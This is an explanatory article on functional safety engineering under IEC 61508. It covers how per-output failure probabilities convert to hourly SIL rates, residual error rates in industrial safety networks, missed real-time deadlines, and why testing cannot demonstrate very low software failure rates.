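Abbott Risk Consulting illustrates this with a controller that keeps a train from moving while its doors are open. The controller must meet SIL 4. The supplier first analyses the hardware to show that it fails dangerously no more than 10⁻⁹ times per operating hour, then has to show that competent people developed the software with suitable SIL 4 methods. If better hardware reduced the failure rate to 10⁻¹⁴ per hour, the software would still need the same work, and a mistake in the door logic would be just as dangerous.

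Engineers often set the probability of software failure to zero in the hardware calculation. Abbott Risk Consulting accepts this as a way of excluding software, as long as nobody reads it as a claim that the software never fails. But it can produce absurd results. Suppose that an accident requires a sensor fault, at 10⁻⁵ per hour, and a failure of the software that should detect it. With the software's failure probability set to zero, the calculated accident rate is

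10⁻⁵ × 0 = 0

The analyst has then removed the whole accident from the calculation. In such cases, the guide suggests reporting the intermediate figure, which here is the sensor's 10⁻⁵.

For the same reason, Abbott Risk Consulting warns engineers to use the table of SILs only to find the appropriate SIL for a required failure rate, not to infer from a SIL how often a finished system will fail. According to the guide, a system developed to SIL 2 might perform as well as expected of SIL 4, and a SIL 4 system might perform as badly as SIL 2.

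### Three components with the same label

Suppose that components A, B and C each carry out a safety function by themselves and meet all the other requirements for SIL 4. Their calculated rates of dangerous failure differ by factors of a thousand:

| Component | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10⁻⁹ | 114,000 years | SIL 4 |
| B | 10⁻¹² | 114 million years | SIL 4 |
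| C | 10⁻¹⁵ | 114 billion years | SIL 4 |

If a machine needs one such function and can tolerate 5 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, the shared label causes no problem. All three components are good enough, so the buyer can choose the cheapest.

Now suppose that a system contains one of each and fails dangerously if any of them does. Its rate is

10⁻⁹ + 10⁻¹² + 10⁻¹⁵ = 1.001001 × 10⁻⁹ per hour

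An engineer who knows only the labels and counts each component at the floor gets a total of 3 × 10⁻⁹. This is three times too high, but it errs on the safe side and may not affect any decision. However, because all three components are labelled SIL 4, the labels don't show which one to improve. Halving A's rate would reduce the total by almost half, whereas replacing B with a second C would reduce it by only 0.1%.

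The error grows with the number of components. If a system may fail at most 10⁻⁸ times per hour, it can contain ten components of type A, 10,000 of type B or ten million of type C. An engineer who counts every SIL 4 component at 10⁻⁹ would allow only ten of any type. A system with 1,000 components of type B would meet the target with a factor of ten to spare, but the same engineer would calculate 10⁻⁶ failures per hour and reject it.

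The smaller figures cover only hardware, so they may not be a reliable guide to the total failure rate. Suppose that B and C run the same software, and that a fault in it causes dangerous failures at a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. Their total rates are then 1.01 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 1.00001 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. The thousandfold difference in the calculated hardware rates becomes a difference of about 1% in the totals, so an engineer who paid extra for C would gain almost nothing.

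## How do failure probabilities per output add up over many outputs?

IEC 61508 defines its bands by dangerous failures per hour or per demand, but many systems are easier to describe by their outputs. A pressure sensor sends readings, a controller recalculates a valve position fifty times a second, and an airport scanner passes or rejects bags. An assertion is a single output that someone or something relies on, and an engineer may know or assume a probability p that it is wrong. Whether p is small enough depends on how many assertions the system makes.

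### Expected failures

Suppose that a system produces N outputs, and that output i fails with probability pᵢ. Count 1 for each output that fails and 0 for each that doesn't. The average count for output i is pᵢ, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so

expected failures = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N

If every output has the same probability p, this is simply Np. A million outputs at 10⁻⁶ each produce one failure on average.

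The average number of failures per day is the sum of the outputs' failure probabilities pᵢ, even if the outputs don't fail independently. Suppose a large table has a row for each day, a column for each of the day's outputs, and a cross wherever an output failed. Counting the crosses by row and dividing by the number of days gives the average number of failures per day. Counting them by column and dividing by the same number gives about the sum of the pᵢ. The total is the same whether the crosses are scattered or packed into a few rows.

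Each pᵢ has to be the overall probability that output i fails, including failures caused by earlier ones. If new faults appear with probability 10⁻⁹ per output, and each also spoils the next three outputs, the overall probability is about 4 × 10⁻⁹ per output. Multiplying N by 10⁻⁹ would give only about a quarter of the expected number of failures.

The terms in the sum can differ widely. *Characterizing and Improving the Resilience of Accelerators in Autonomous Robots* (2021) calculates a circuit's failure rate by multiplying each component's size, its raw fault rate per megabit, and the fraction of its faults that silently corrupt the output, then adding up the results. Suppose two memories have a raw rate of 100 FIT (failures per billion hours) per megabit. If the first has 8 megabits and 1% of its faults silently corrupt the output, it contributes 8 FIT. If the second has 1 megabit and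 20% of its faults do so, it contributes 20 FIT. The total is 28 FIT, or 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, and most of it comes from the smaller memory.

### From outputs to hours

To compare a probability per output with the SIL table, multiply it by the number of outputs per hour:

failures per hour = p × outputs per hour

A system that makes 1,000 assertions a second, each wrong with probability 10⁻⁹, fails

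10⁻⁹ × 1,000 × 3,600 = 3.6 × 10⁻³ times per hour

or about once every 12 days. The SIL 1 band ends at 10⁻⁵ per hour, so this rate is 360 times too high for even the least strict level. The figure of 10⁻⁹ per assertion looks like the lower edge of SIL 4, but the two agree only for a system that makes one assertion an hour:

| Outputs per hour, each failing with probability 10⁻⁹ | Failures per hour | Band containing that rate |
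|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | SIL 4 |
| 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 |
| More than 10,000 | More than 10⁻⁵ | None |

Ten thousand outputs an hour is slightly less than three a second.

The same formula works backwards. If the system with 1,000 assertions a second may fail only 10⁻⁹ times per hour, each assertion may fail with a probability of at most

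10⁻⁹ ÷ 3,600,000 ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁶

Expected failures per year are often easier to picture than hourly rates:

| Probability per output | 1,000 outputs a day | 1 million a day | 86.4 million a day (1,000 a second) | 1 billion a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.37 | 365 | 31,500 | 365,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.37 | 32 | 365 |
| 10⁻¹² | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.032 | 0.37 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ |

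At 1,000 outputs a day, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per output means one failure about every 2,700 years on average, and few people would pay to reduce it. At a billion outputs a day, the same probability means an average of one failure a day, and reducing it to 10⁻¹² would lower that to one about every 2.7 years.

These are failures of any kind, whereas PFH counts only dangerous ones. If one wrong assertion in 1,000 puts somebody at risk, the rate of 3.6 × 10⁻³ falls to 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, within the SIL 1 band. But someone then has to justify the figure of one in 1,000, since the dangerous failure rate is proportional to it, just as it is to p.

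The failure rate also depends on which hours the engineer counts. If the system runs for only one hour a day, it still fails 3.6 × 10⁻³ times per operating hour, but only 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ times per calendar hour. The calendar-hour rate would be misleading if people are near the machine only while it runs, because it includes 23 idle hours a day.

### The chance of at least one failure

Sometimes a single failure is already too many, and the number of interest is the chance that any failure happens at all. If the outputs fail independently, all N succeed with probability (1 − p)^N, so

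chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−Np)

The approximation is very good for small p, because ln(1 − p) is then almost exactly −p. For the system with 1,000 assertions a second, Np is 0.0864 over a day, and the chance of at least one failure is 8.3%. Over a year, Np is about 31.5, and the chance of no failures is roughly 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

Without independence this formula can be badly wrong, but a simple limit called the union bound still holds:

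chance of at least one failure ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N

For the day, the upper bound is 8.64%, close to the 8.3% that independence gives. For the year, the upper bound is 31.5, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1. The chance is also at least the largest single pᵢ, but with a million equal outputs the range between the two bounds is very wide.

How far the true chance lies below the union bound depends on how much the failures cluster:

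expected failures = (chance of at least one failure) × (average number of failures when there is at least one)

Consider a system with a million outputs a day, each of which fails with probability 10⁻⁶. It has one expected failure a day, however the failures are arranged:

| How outputs fail | Expected failures per day | Chance of at least one failure in a day | Failures on a day that has any |
|---|---|---|---|
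| Independently | 1 | 63% | 1.6 on average |
| In fixed groups of 100, with the groups independent | 1 | 1% | Almost always 100 |
| All of the day's outputs together | 1 | 0.0001% | 1,000,000 |

In the last case, a day with failures occurs about once every 2,700 years. An engineer who assumed independence would overestimate the chance of such a day and greatly underestimate how many failures could occur on it.

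The type of harm determines which column matters. If each wrong output takes the same effort to correct, the expected number is enough. If operators can deal with five false readings in an hour but not a hundred, they also need to know about clusters. PFH is an average frequency, so it can't distinguish these cases. Someone must also decide what to count as a failure. A fault that spoils 100 messages in one second might reasonably count as one dangerous failure of the safety function, which would make the hourly rate a hundred times lower than if each wrong message were counted.

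Dependence causes much more trouble when a design relies on two things not failing together. An engineer can add failure probabilities without knowing anything about dependence, but multiplying them, as with the tank's two protections, is valid only if the failures are independent. Writing two programs separately does not guarantee independence. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, cite controlled experiments, notably one by Knight and Leveson, in which separately developed versions did not fail independently. They still recommend using different versions, because the same experiment found considerable benefits on average, but they object to multiplying the versions' failure probabilities.

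### Adding functions together

The same addition applies to whole safety functions. If a system has 100 functions and fails dangerously when any one of them does, and each has a PFH of 10⁻⁸, the total is

100 × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻⁶ per hour

Each function is in the SIL 3 band, but the total is in the SIL 1 band. (The total counts a simultaneous failure of two functions twice, which makes it slightly pessimistic.)

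Knowing the SIL of each function isn't enough to tell which band their total PFH falls in. Two SIL 3 functions with a PFH of 4 × 10⁻⁸ each add up to 8 × 10⁻⁸, which is still in the SIL 3 band. If each has a PFH of 6 × 10⁻⁸, the total is 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, which is in the SIL 2 band.

Machine builders therefore add the rates. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) illustrates this with an emergency stop from a Siemens application example. The controller contributes 2 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, its input module 1 × 10⁻⁹ and its output module 2 × 10⁻⁹, for a total of 5 × 10⁻⁹. The stop button and its monitoring add 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ under ISO 13849-1, or 1.19 × 10⁻¹⁰ under IEC 62061, the other machinery standard. The two figures for the button differ by a factor of almost eight, but the totals for button and controller differ by only about 15%, because the controller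 accounts for most of each total. The contactors that cut the power also add to the rate.

### Rounding errors

Ordinary computer arithmetic can lose a very small probability when subtracting it from 1. Most programs and spreadsheets store numbers in double precision, which keeps about 16 significant digits. Just below 1, the numbers it can represent are about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart, so a computer rounds 1 − 10⁻¹⁷ to exactly 1.

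A program that calculates 1 − (1 − p)^N directly with p = 10⁻¹⁷ therefore returns zero for every N, even though the correct answer at N = 10¹⁷ is 63%. Single precision, a shorter format, already fails this way at p = 10⁻⁸.

Slightly larger failure probabilities are not rounded to zero, but they are inaccurate. For the 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ calculated above, the nearest available success probability is 1 − 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁶, which makes the failure probability 20% too high.

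The remedy is to store the failure probability rather than the success probability. Double precision has no difficulty with 10⁻¹⁷ itself, or even with 10⁻³⁰⁰, because it loses the digits only when it has to combine them with a 1. The expected number of failures, Np, then needs no special care. For the chance of at least one independent failure, most programming languages offer two functions that remain accurate near zero: log1p(x), which calculates ln(1 + x), and expm1(x), which calculates eˣ − 1. The formula becomes

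−expm1(N × log1p(−p))

A database that records only "reliability = 1.0" has the same problem. A component that fails once in 10¹⁷ uses and one that fails once in 10²⁰ will have identical entries, which imply that neither ever fails, and no later calculation can recover the two failure rates from them.

### Safety messages on a network

Industrial networks are an example of converting a probability per output into an hourly rate. A safety function often depends on messages, such as those sent from a light curtain that detects a hand near a press to the controller that stops the press. According to the 61508 Association's *Functional Safety and Communications* (2024), IEC 61508 requires designers to estimate how often a communication error could go undetected and to include that rate with the random failures.

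The current text of IEC 61784-3, the IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2024), lets designers treat the network as a "black channel", meaning that nobody has to show that its cables, switches and radios meet IEC 61508. The sending and receiving devices add their own protection instead, such as a counter, a sender code and a checksum. Designers then estimate the residual error rate, which is how often a bad message passes all these checks.

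Doebbert, Beuster and colleagues (2022), in *Testbed for Functional Safety-Relevant Wireless Communication Based on IO-Link Wireless and 5G*, set out the formula:

λ = (RR_T + RR_A + RR_M + RR_I) × m

Here λ is the residual error rate per hour and m is the number of logical connections that the safety function uses. A connection from a sensor to a controller and another from the controller to a motor would make m = 2. The four terms are hourly rates for different errors:

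| Term | Undetected error | How designers estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| RR_T | The receiver accepts an old or delayed message as current | Rate of out-of-date messages × chance that the counter value looks acceptable × chance that other timing checks miss it |
| RR_A | The receiver accepts a message from the wrong sender | Taken as zero if a checksum protects the sender code and misrouted messages are no more frequent than normal ones |
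| RR_M | An ordinary message passes for a safety message | Rate of such messages, 10⁻³ per hour per device by default, × chance that every safety field matches by accident |
| RR_I | The receiver accepts corrupted content | Chance that the checksum misses the corruption × messages per hour × chance that other checks also miss it |

The last row is the conversion from outputs to hours, with one extra factor. The row for ordinary messages usually contributes almost nothing. With a 16-bit sender code, a 16-bit counter with only one valid value and a 32-bit checksum, the probability of an accidental match is 2⁻⁶⁴, and the rate is about 5 × 10⁻²³ per hour.

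Communication is supposed to use at most one per cent of the dangerous failure rate that the SIL allows. For SIL 3, the upper limit is 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, so one per cent is 10⁻⁹. Doebbert and colleagues apply the one per cent to all communication together, while *Communication PFH* (PS-cE, 2023), an expert answer on the user forum of the PROFINET industrial network, applies it to each connection. With two connections, the total is 10⁻⁹ on the first reading and 2 × 10⁻⁹ on the second, a difference of about one per cent of the function's allowance. Both sources treat the figure as a recommendation.

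The table in Schwarz and Börcsök's *Adaptive Communication Protocols* (2024) gives the communication channel a limit of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour for SIL 4, a tenth of the lowest value in the SIL table.

The limit per message is far smaller still. If a SIL 3 function uses two connections with 100 messages a second on each, it handles 720,000 messages an hour. If all communication together may use 10⁻⁹ per hour, and corruption is the only significant error, the chance that a message is corrupted and nobody notices must be at most

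10⁻⁹ ÷ 720,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵

Whether a checksum can achieve this depends strongly on how noisy the network is. Designers must assume that each bit arrives wrong with probability 10⁻² unless they can prove a lower rate. Suppose a message has 100 bits, including a 32-bit checksum that catches every error affecting up to five bits. Six or more bits are wrong in about 0.05% of messages. If such a message passes the check with probability 2⁻³², or 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, the chance of an undetected error is about 1.2 × 10⁻¹³ per message, nearly 90 times too high. If each bit arrives wrong with probability 10⁻³ instead, the chance is about 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁹, which easily meets the target.

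A tenfold change in the noise altered the result by a factor of almost half a million. Schwarz and Börcsök therefore argue that the system should treat the failure rate of a wireless link as a variable, monitor it, and switch to a stronger checksum when the noise increases.

The units in their formula are also easy to confuse. Converting a rate per second to a rate per hour means multiplying by 3,600, but Schwarz and Börcsök multiply by 360,000. The extra factor of 100 presumably scales the communication channel's one per cent share up to the whole safety function. If so, the result should be compared with the limit for the whole function, since comparing it with the channel's limit would be a hundred times too strict.

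### Limiting the number of errors

Designers can also limit the exposure. OPC UA, a widely used standard for exchanging industrial data, has a safety layer that discards every message in which it detects an error. If another error follows within a period that depends on the SIL, the receiver switches to safe values, and an operator has to acknowledge the fault before normal operation resumes.

The calculation in the OPC Foundation's *9.3.1 Probabilistic considerations (informative)* therefore doesn't need to know how many messages the system sends. A working safety function can have at most 10, 1 or 0.1 errors an hour, depending on the setting, because otherwise it would keep shutting down. The chance that the checksum misses an error, once one has occurred, is at most 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. Multiplying the two gives the hourly rates in the OPC Foundation's *9.4 PFH and PFD values of a logical safety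 communication link*:

| Minimum time between errors | Errors per hour | Undetected errors per hour, per connection | Permitted up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 10 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | SIL 2 |
| 60 minutes | 1 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | SIL 3 |
| 600 minutes | 0.1 | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | SIL 4 |

In each row, the rate is 0.4% of the upper limit for that SIL. Two connections would use 0.8%, which is within the one per cent limit on either reading, but three would use 1.2% and exceed the limit if it applies to the total. The trade-off is lower availability, and on a noisy network a SIL 4 function would stop so often that nobody could use it.

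The figure of 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ is slightly higher than 2⁻³², the chance that a completely scrambled message matches a 32-bit checksum. The OPC Foundation calculated it by checking every permitted message length across the full range of bit error probabilities. It also shows that the same checksum misses errors several orders of magnitude more often at some message lengths that its safety layer does not support. The checksum does not always perform worst at the highest noise level. The IEC's fourth edition dropped an approximate formula for checksums partly because the formula could give optimistic results.

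These calculations usually assume that each bit goes wrong independently. The assumption matters here because a checksum fails only when several particular bits in one message are wrong together, though it wouldn't matter for a simple count of wrong bits. *On the Security of IO-Link Wireless Communication in the Safety Domain* (2022) warns that the independent model may describe several types of error poorly, particularly when the network also uses security algorithms. With some kinds of encryption, for example, one wrong bit on the radio link scrambles a whole block of bits during decryption. A 2024 amendment to IEC 61784-3 added a model for faults that affect several neighbouring bits at once.

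### Missed deadlines

A control program can fail by being late. The computer that controls an aircraft's elevators might have to read its sensors and calculate a new position every 20 milliseconds. Each run of the program is a job with a deadline, and analysts can estimate the probability that a job misses its deadline.

Regulators and customers want failure rates stated per hour. Guo, Vaidhun and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed-Criticality Scheduling upon Permitted Failure Probability and Dynamic Priority*, note that certification of many safety-critical real-time systems depends on a maximum number of failures per hour. Burns and Littlewood explain that an hourly rate also suits the mathematics, because jobs take a few tens of milliseconds while failures might be thousands of hours apart. On the longer timescale, failures look like points scattered along a continuous timeline.

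A system that runs one job every 20 milliseconds runs 180,000 jobs an hour. Burns and Littlewood use a rate of 10⁻⁴ missed deadlines per hour as an example, which is about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per job in this system. A rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour is about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ per job.

Several programs usually share one processor, and analysts can add up their probabilities over the period in which the whole schedule repeats. Suppose that one program runs every 10 milliseconds and misses its deadline with probability 10⁻¹², while another runs every 25 milliseconds and misses with probability 10⁻¹¹. The schedule repeats every 50 milliseconds, with five jobs of the first program and two of the second:

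5 × 10⁻¹² + 2 × 10⁻¹¹ = 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per repetition

There are 72,000 repetitions an hour, so the total is 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ missed deadlines per hour. If every miss is dangerous, the pair is in the SIL 1 band, because its rate is nearly twice the upper limit for SIL 2. By the union bound, the chance of at least one miss in an hour is at most 1.8 × 10⁻⁶. This holds even if the two programs slow each other down, as long as the two probabilities already include that effect.

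Jobs of the same program can have different probabilities of being late. *Dawn of the Dead(line Misses)* (2024) distinguishes the long-run miss rate from the worst-case deadline failure probability, which is the highest probability that any single job misses its deadline. Multiplying this worst-case probability by the number of jobs gives an upper limit on the expected number of misses, but that limit may be much too high if only one job in a hundred has a crowded schedule.

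The number of missed deadlines depends heavily on how the system handles a late job. Suppose a program runs every 20 milliseconds and normally needs 15, but one job needs 50. If the system lets it finish, the next job starts 30 milliseconds late. Each later job recovers only 5 milliseconds, so six jobs in a row miss their deadlines, counting the slow one. If the system aborts the slow job at its deadline, only that job fails, but it produces no result, and a slightly late result might have been better than none.

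Many machines can tolerate one missed update by holding the previous position for another 20 milliseconds. If so, the dangerous event is two misses in a row, and dependence becomes decisive. Suppose that an overrun happens in one job in ten million. If misses are independent, two particular consecutive jobs both miss with probability 10⁻¹⁴, which amounts to

180,000 × 10⁻¹⁴ = 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ per hour

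and falls in the SIL 4 band. If every overrun also delays the next job, the rate is

180,000 × 10⁻⁷ = 1.8 × 10⁻² per hour

or about one dangerous event every two days. The two results differ by a factor of ten million, although the probability of an overrun is the same.

Several jobs can also be slow for the same reason. A program that analyses camera images may take longer while the scene is complicated, so a slow job is more likely to be followed by another. *Efficiently bounding deadline miss probabilities of Markov chain real-time tasks* (Friebe, Marković and colleagues, 2024) models this with hidden states, such as "simple scene" and "complicated scene", and a probability of moving from one to another between jobs. It uses this model to calculate upper limits on the probability of missing a deadline.

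Even without such effects, the worst case is easy to get wrong. In ordinary scheduling theory, with fixed priorities on one processor, a program responds most slowly when all the more urgent programs start at the same moment as it does. Researchers had extended this rule to probabilities to calculate the worst-case chance of a missed deadline. Chen, Günzel and colleagues refuted the extension in *Critical Instant for Probabilistic Timing Guarantees*. An analyst who relied on it could therefore have underestimated that chance, even after following every step correctly.

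*Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)* (Broster, 2015) describes PROXIMA, a European project on multicore processors, for which it is practically impossible to work out the longest time a program could take. The project deliberately adds random variation to the low-level timing so that analysts can calculate the probability that a program overruns. Broster, who managed a company that sells timing tools, says this probability can be well below 10⁻⁹ per hour.

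Such a figure covers only lateness, so it doesn't count a program that finishes on time with the wrong valve position as a failure. Burns and Littlewood likewise restrict their analysis to timing and assume that the specified deadlines are correct. If an aircraft needs a new elevator position every 20 milliseconds to fly stably but the specification allows 40, the computer can meet every deadline while the aircraft becomes uncontrollable.

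## Can a failure rate below the bands be demonstrated by testing or experience?

For a function that acts on demand, testing can support very small failure probabilities if testers can simulate demands quickly and check every result. For a system that runs continuously, nobody can test long enough to show even 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour before the system enters service. Experience with a large fleet gets closer, but only if the hours come from the same software, used in the same way, and every failure was recorded.

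### The length of a failure-free test

Suppose that a safety function fails with probability p on each demand, and that testers run n independent demands. The chance that they see no failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

For 95% confidence, the testers choose n so that a function with failure probability p would get through the test by luck only 5% of the time:

e^(−np) = 0.05, so n = ln(20) ÷ p ≈ 3/p

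For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The same formula works for continuous operation, with hours in place of demands and a failure rate in place of p. A claim of 10⁻⁹ per hour at 95% confidence therefore needs

3 ÷ 10⁻⁹ = 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours

which is about 342,000 years on one unit, or 34 years on 10,000 units. A claim of 10⁻¹² per hour would take the same 10,000 units 34,000 years.

| Level | Hours to show a rate below the top of the band | On one unit | Hours to show a rate at the bottom of the band | On one unit |
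|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 3 × 10⁸ | 34,000 years | 3 × 10⁹ | 342,000 years |
| SIL 3 | 3 × 10⁷ | 3,400 years | 3 × 10⁸ | 34,000 years |
| SIL 2 | 3 × 10⁶ | 340 years | 3 × 10⁷ | 3,400 years |
| SIL 1 | 3 × 10⁵ | 34 years | 3 × 10⁶ | 340 years |

In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (2015), Ladkin and Littlewood calculate the required hours from the highest failure rate in each band, since any lower rate also meets the level. An advisory annex to IEC 61508, reprinted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022), uses the lowest rate and so requires ten times as many hours.

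If one failure occurs during the test, the evidence still counts, but the required length rises from 3/p to about 4.7/p, as long as nobody changes the software. In practice, engineers will want to fix a dangerous fault, and testing of the repaired program then has to start from zero.

Butler and Finelli, two researchers at NASA, made the best-known version of this argument in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a flight computer with an allowed failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight, or 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. At that rate, a computer would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure. Testing ten computers at once would reduce the average wait for a failure to 114,000 years, and they thought the cost of fault-tolerant computers would rarely allow more than ten.

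Littlewood and Strigini also concluded in 1993 that nobody could demonstrate such a rate in advance. In *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (2022), they expected this to remain true.

### Extrapolating from repairs

Testers normally repair a program when it fails and then continue testing, so failures become rarer. A reliability growth model fits a curve to this improvement and uses it to estimate the failure rate of the latest version. This seems to save time, because nobody has to test that version for 3/p hours.

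Butler and Finelli tried it on six programs from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. In one of them, the probability of failure per input was 0.98 after the first repair and 0.00077 after the sixth. On the fitted curve, failures become about four times rarer with each repair. To meet the ten-hour flight target, a computer that handles ten inputs a second may fail on no more than 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ of them. According to the curve, the program would reach that level after 23 repairs.

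To make the last of those repairs, the testers first have to find the bug, which affects about one input in 10¹⁴. At ten inputs a second, that would take 340,000 years on average. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Butler and Finelli also tried a much easier case, with one input a minute, a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour and tests that run a thousand times faster than real use. In the model, the last bug still took 19 to 66 years to find. The model saves little time because the last bug is nearly as rare as the failures that the target permits. Even these figures are optimistic, since they assume that a line through six points, none below 7 × 10⁻⁴, continues straight down to 10⁻¹⁵.

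### Writing the program more than once

Another possible shortcut is to have three teams write the same program separately and let the system take a majority vote. Suppose that each version fails on one run in a million. Testers can show that for a single version with 3 million runs, which take 35 days at one a second. If the versions fail independently, the probability that two or more fail on the same run is

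3p² = 3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹²

At one run a second, that makes about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour after about a month of testing, which is almost in the SIL 4 band.

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the independence assumption. Without it, Butler and Finelli calculate that the probability of a system failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about 10⁻². They also show that testing can't establish whether the assumption holds. Suppose each version fails 10⁻⁵ times per hour. If the versions were independent, joint failures would happen about 10⁻¹⁰ times per hour, but suppose they really happen 10⁻⁷ times per hour. A test lasting 100 years would have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. The testers might then conclude that the versions were independent and so underestimate the failure rate by a factor of several hundred.

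Showing directly that joint failures are as rare as the target for the whole system would take as long as testing the whole system. A more sophisticated model of joint failures wouldn't help, because someone would have to check it against programs that almost never fail.

The Knight and Leveson experiment used much less reliable programs. Butler and Finelli report that its 27 versions failed on an average of 0.07% of a million inputs, and that joint failures were common enough for the experimenters to reject independence at the 99% confidence level. Other researchers later got the same result in their own experiments. One likely reason is that some inputs are hard for everybody. Daniels and Tudor point out that since all the teams worked from one set of requirements, a mistake in those requirements would have appeared in every version.

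Hatton, whom Daniels and Tudor cite, used the same data to estimate how much separate versions still help. He concluded that a majority vote among three is five to nine times as reliable as a single version. With an average failure probability of 0.0007, independence would predict an improvement of

p ÷ 3p² = 1 ÷ (3 × 0.0007) ≈ 480 times

An engineer who multiplied the failure probabilities would therefore have underestimated the chance of the programs failing together by a factor of at least fifty, even at this modest level of reliability. The error could be larger or smaller for better programs, and no feasible experiment could measure it.

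### Functions that testers can exercise quickly

The long test times come from continuous operation. Butler and Finelli note that 16 days of testing could show that a system meets their flight target if it receives one input a month and testers can exercise it in a tenth of a second. They set this case aside because the system isn't real-time, but it resembles many low-demand safety functions.

The tank's safety function faces a demand once every five years. To show a PFD of 10⁻⁵, the floor of the SIL 4 band, testers need 300,000 simulated demands without a failure, which takes 208 days at one a minute. Showing a PFD of 10⁻⁶, which is below the floor, would take 3 million demands, or 35 days at one a second.

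The protection software at Sizewell B had to meet a less extreme target of 10⁻³. Early tests were not representative of real demands, but according to Littlewood and Strigini, statistical testing eventually demonstrated the target with high confidence. By the formula above, 99% confidence takes 4,600 demands.

Ashmore argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that ordinary computers have made much larger tests practical. His team at the British defence laboratory Dstl tested a control algorithm already in service, running 320 cases a second on each processor core. At that speed, the 4.6 million tests needed to demonstrate a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ with 99% confidence take four hours on one core. Most of the time went on checking the answers against a formal specification, as the algorithm alone could run about a million cases a second.

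Some programs are small enough to test completely. Three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags have 2²⁷, or 134 million, possible combinations, and 32 cores could test them all in under four hours. If the output depends only on those inputs and the checks are correct, a complete test finds every failing input, regardless of how often each input occurs in service. For a monitoring program with more inputs, testers may still be able to test every input that should trigger a shutdown, but they would have to deal with unnecessary shutdowns separately.

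Ashmore also has a good reason for wanting a number, even a rough one. Suppose that an accident happens if component C fails, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. C has a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ and the backup has one of 10⁻². Engineers who give the program an implausible figure such as 10⁻³¹ will concentrate on improving C. If the evidence supports only 10⁻² for the program, the program and its backup together contribute

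10⁻² × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁴

which is ten times as much as C.

Ashmore doesn't claim that his method works for all software. The requirements might be wrong, the test computer might differ from the one in service, and some programs' outputs can't be checked automatically. For real-time software, he accepts that demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour would take 4.6 million hours of testing, which he considers barely plausible. These tests also cover only the software. A valve that sticks on 4.4 × 10⁻³ of demands, like the yearly-tested valve in the first example, keeps the whole safety function in the SIL 2 band even if the software is perfect.

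### When the failure-free hours count

The 3/p formula assumes that every trial has the same probability of failure, whatever happened in earlier trials. Daniels and Tudor object that software rarely behaves like this. A program that adds one to a 16-bit counter on every run may work 65,535 times and fail on the next. One that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without a failure, and stop working the next day. They also note that running a million copies for an hour each gives a million hours of operation, but would never reveal a fault that appears in the second hour.

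Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that these examples break the method's rules rather than show that the method is wrong. Engineers have to define what counts as a trial. He describes a simplified device that issues a command to shut down a nuclear reactor if a warning signal stays on for a set time. The device clears all its memory after each command, so the next trial starts from the same state and no counter can carry over. In the leap-year example, the date is an input, and a record that contains no 29 February can't support a claim about that date.

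Ladkin is right about the mathematics, and Daniels and Tudor accept that the model may suit a simple interlock with no memory. In practice, though, engineers have to know about the counter or the date before they can allow for it. Ladkin and Littlewood themselves describe a developer who assured assessors that a program didn't depend on satellite navigation signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

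Operating history raises the same problem on a larger scale. Developers often hope to show that existing software is "proven in use", meaning that its record justifies a safety integrity level whether or not its makers followed the standard. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client who wants to use an operating system for a SIL 3 function and has logs of about 10⁸ failure-free hours, three times the 3 × 10⁷ hours in the table above.

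They would not accept the claim on those numbers alone. An operating system keeps information in memory for as long as it runs, so a single trial lasts from start-up to shutdown, and its input is everything that arrives in between, including the timing. Almost no such sequence happens twice. At least one widely used system, Linux, even keeps some memory from one run to the next to generate random numbers.

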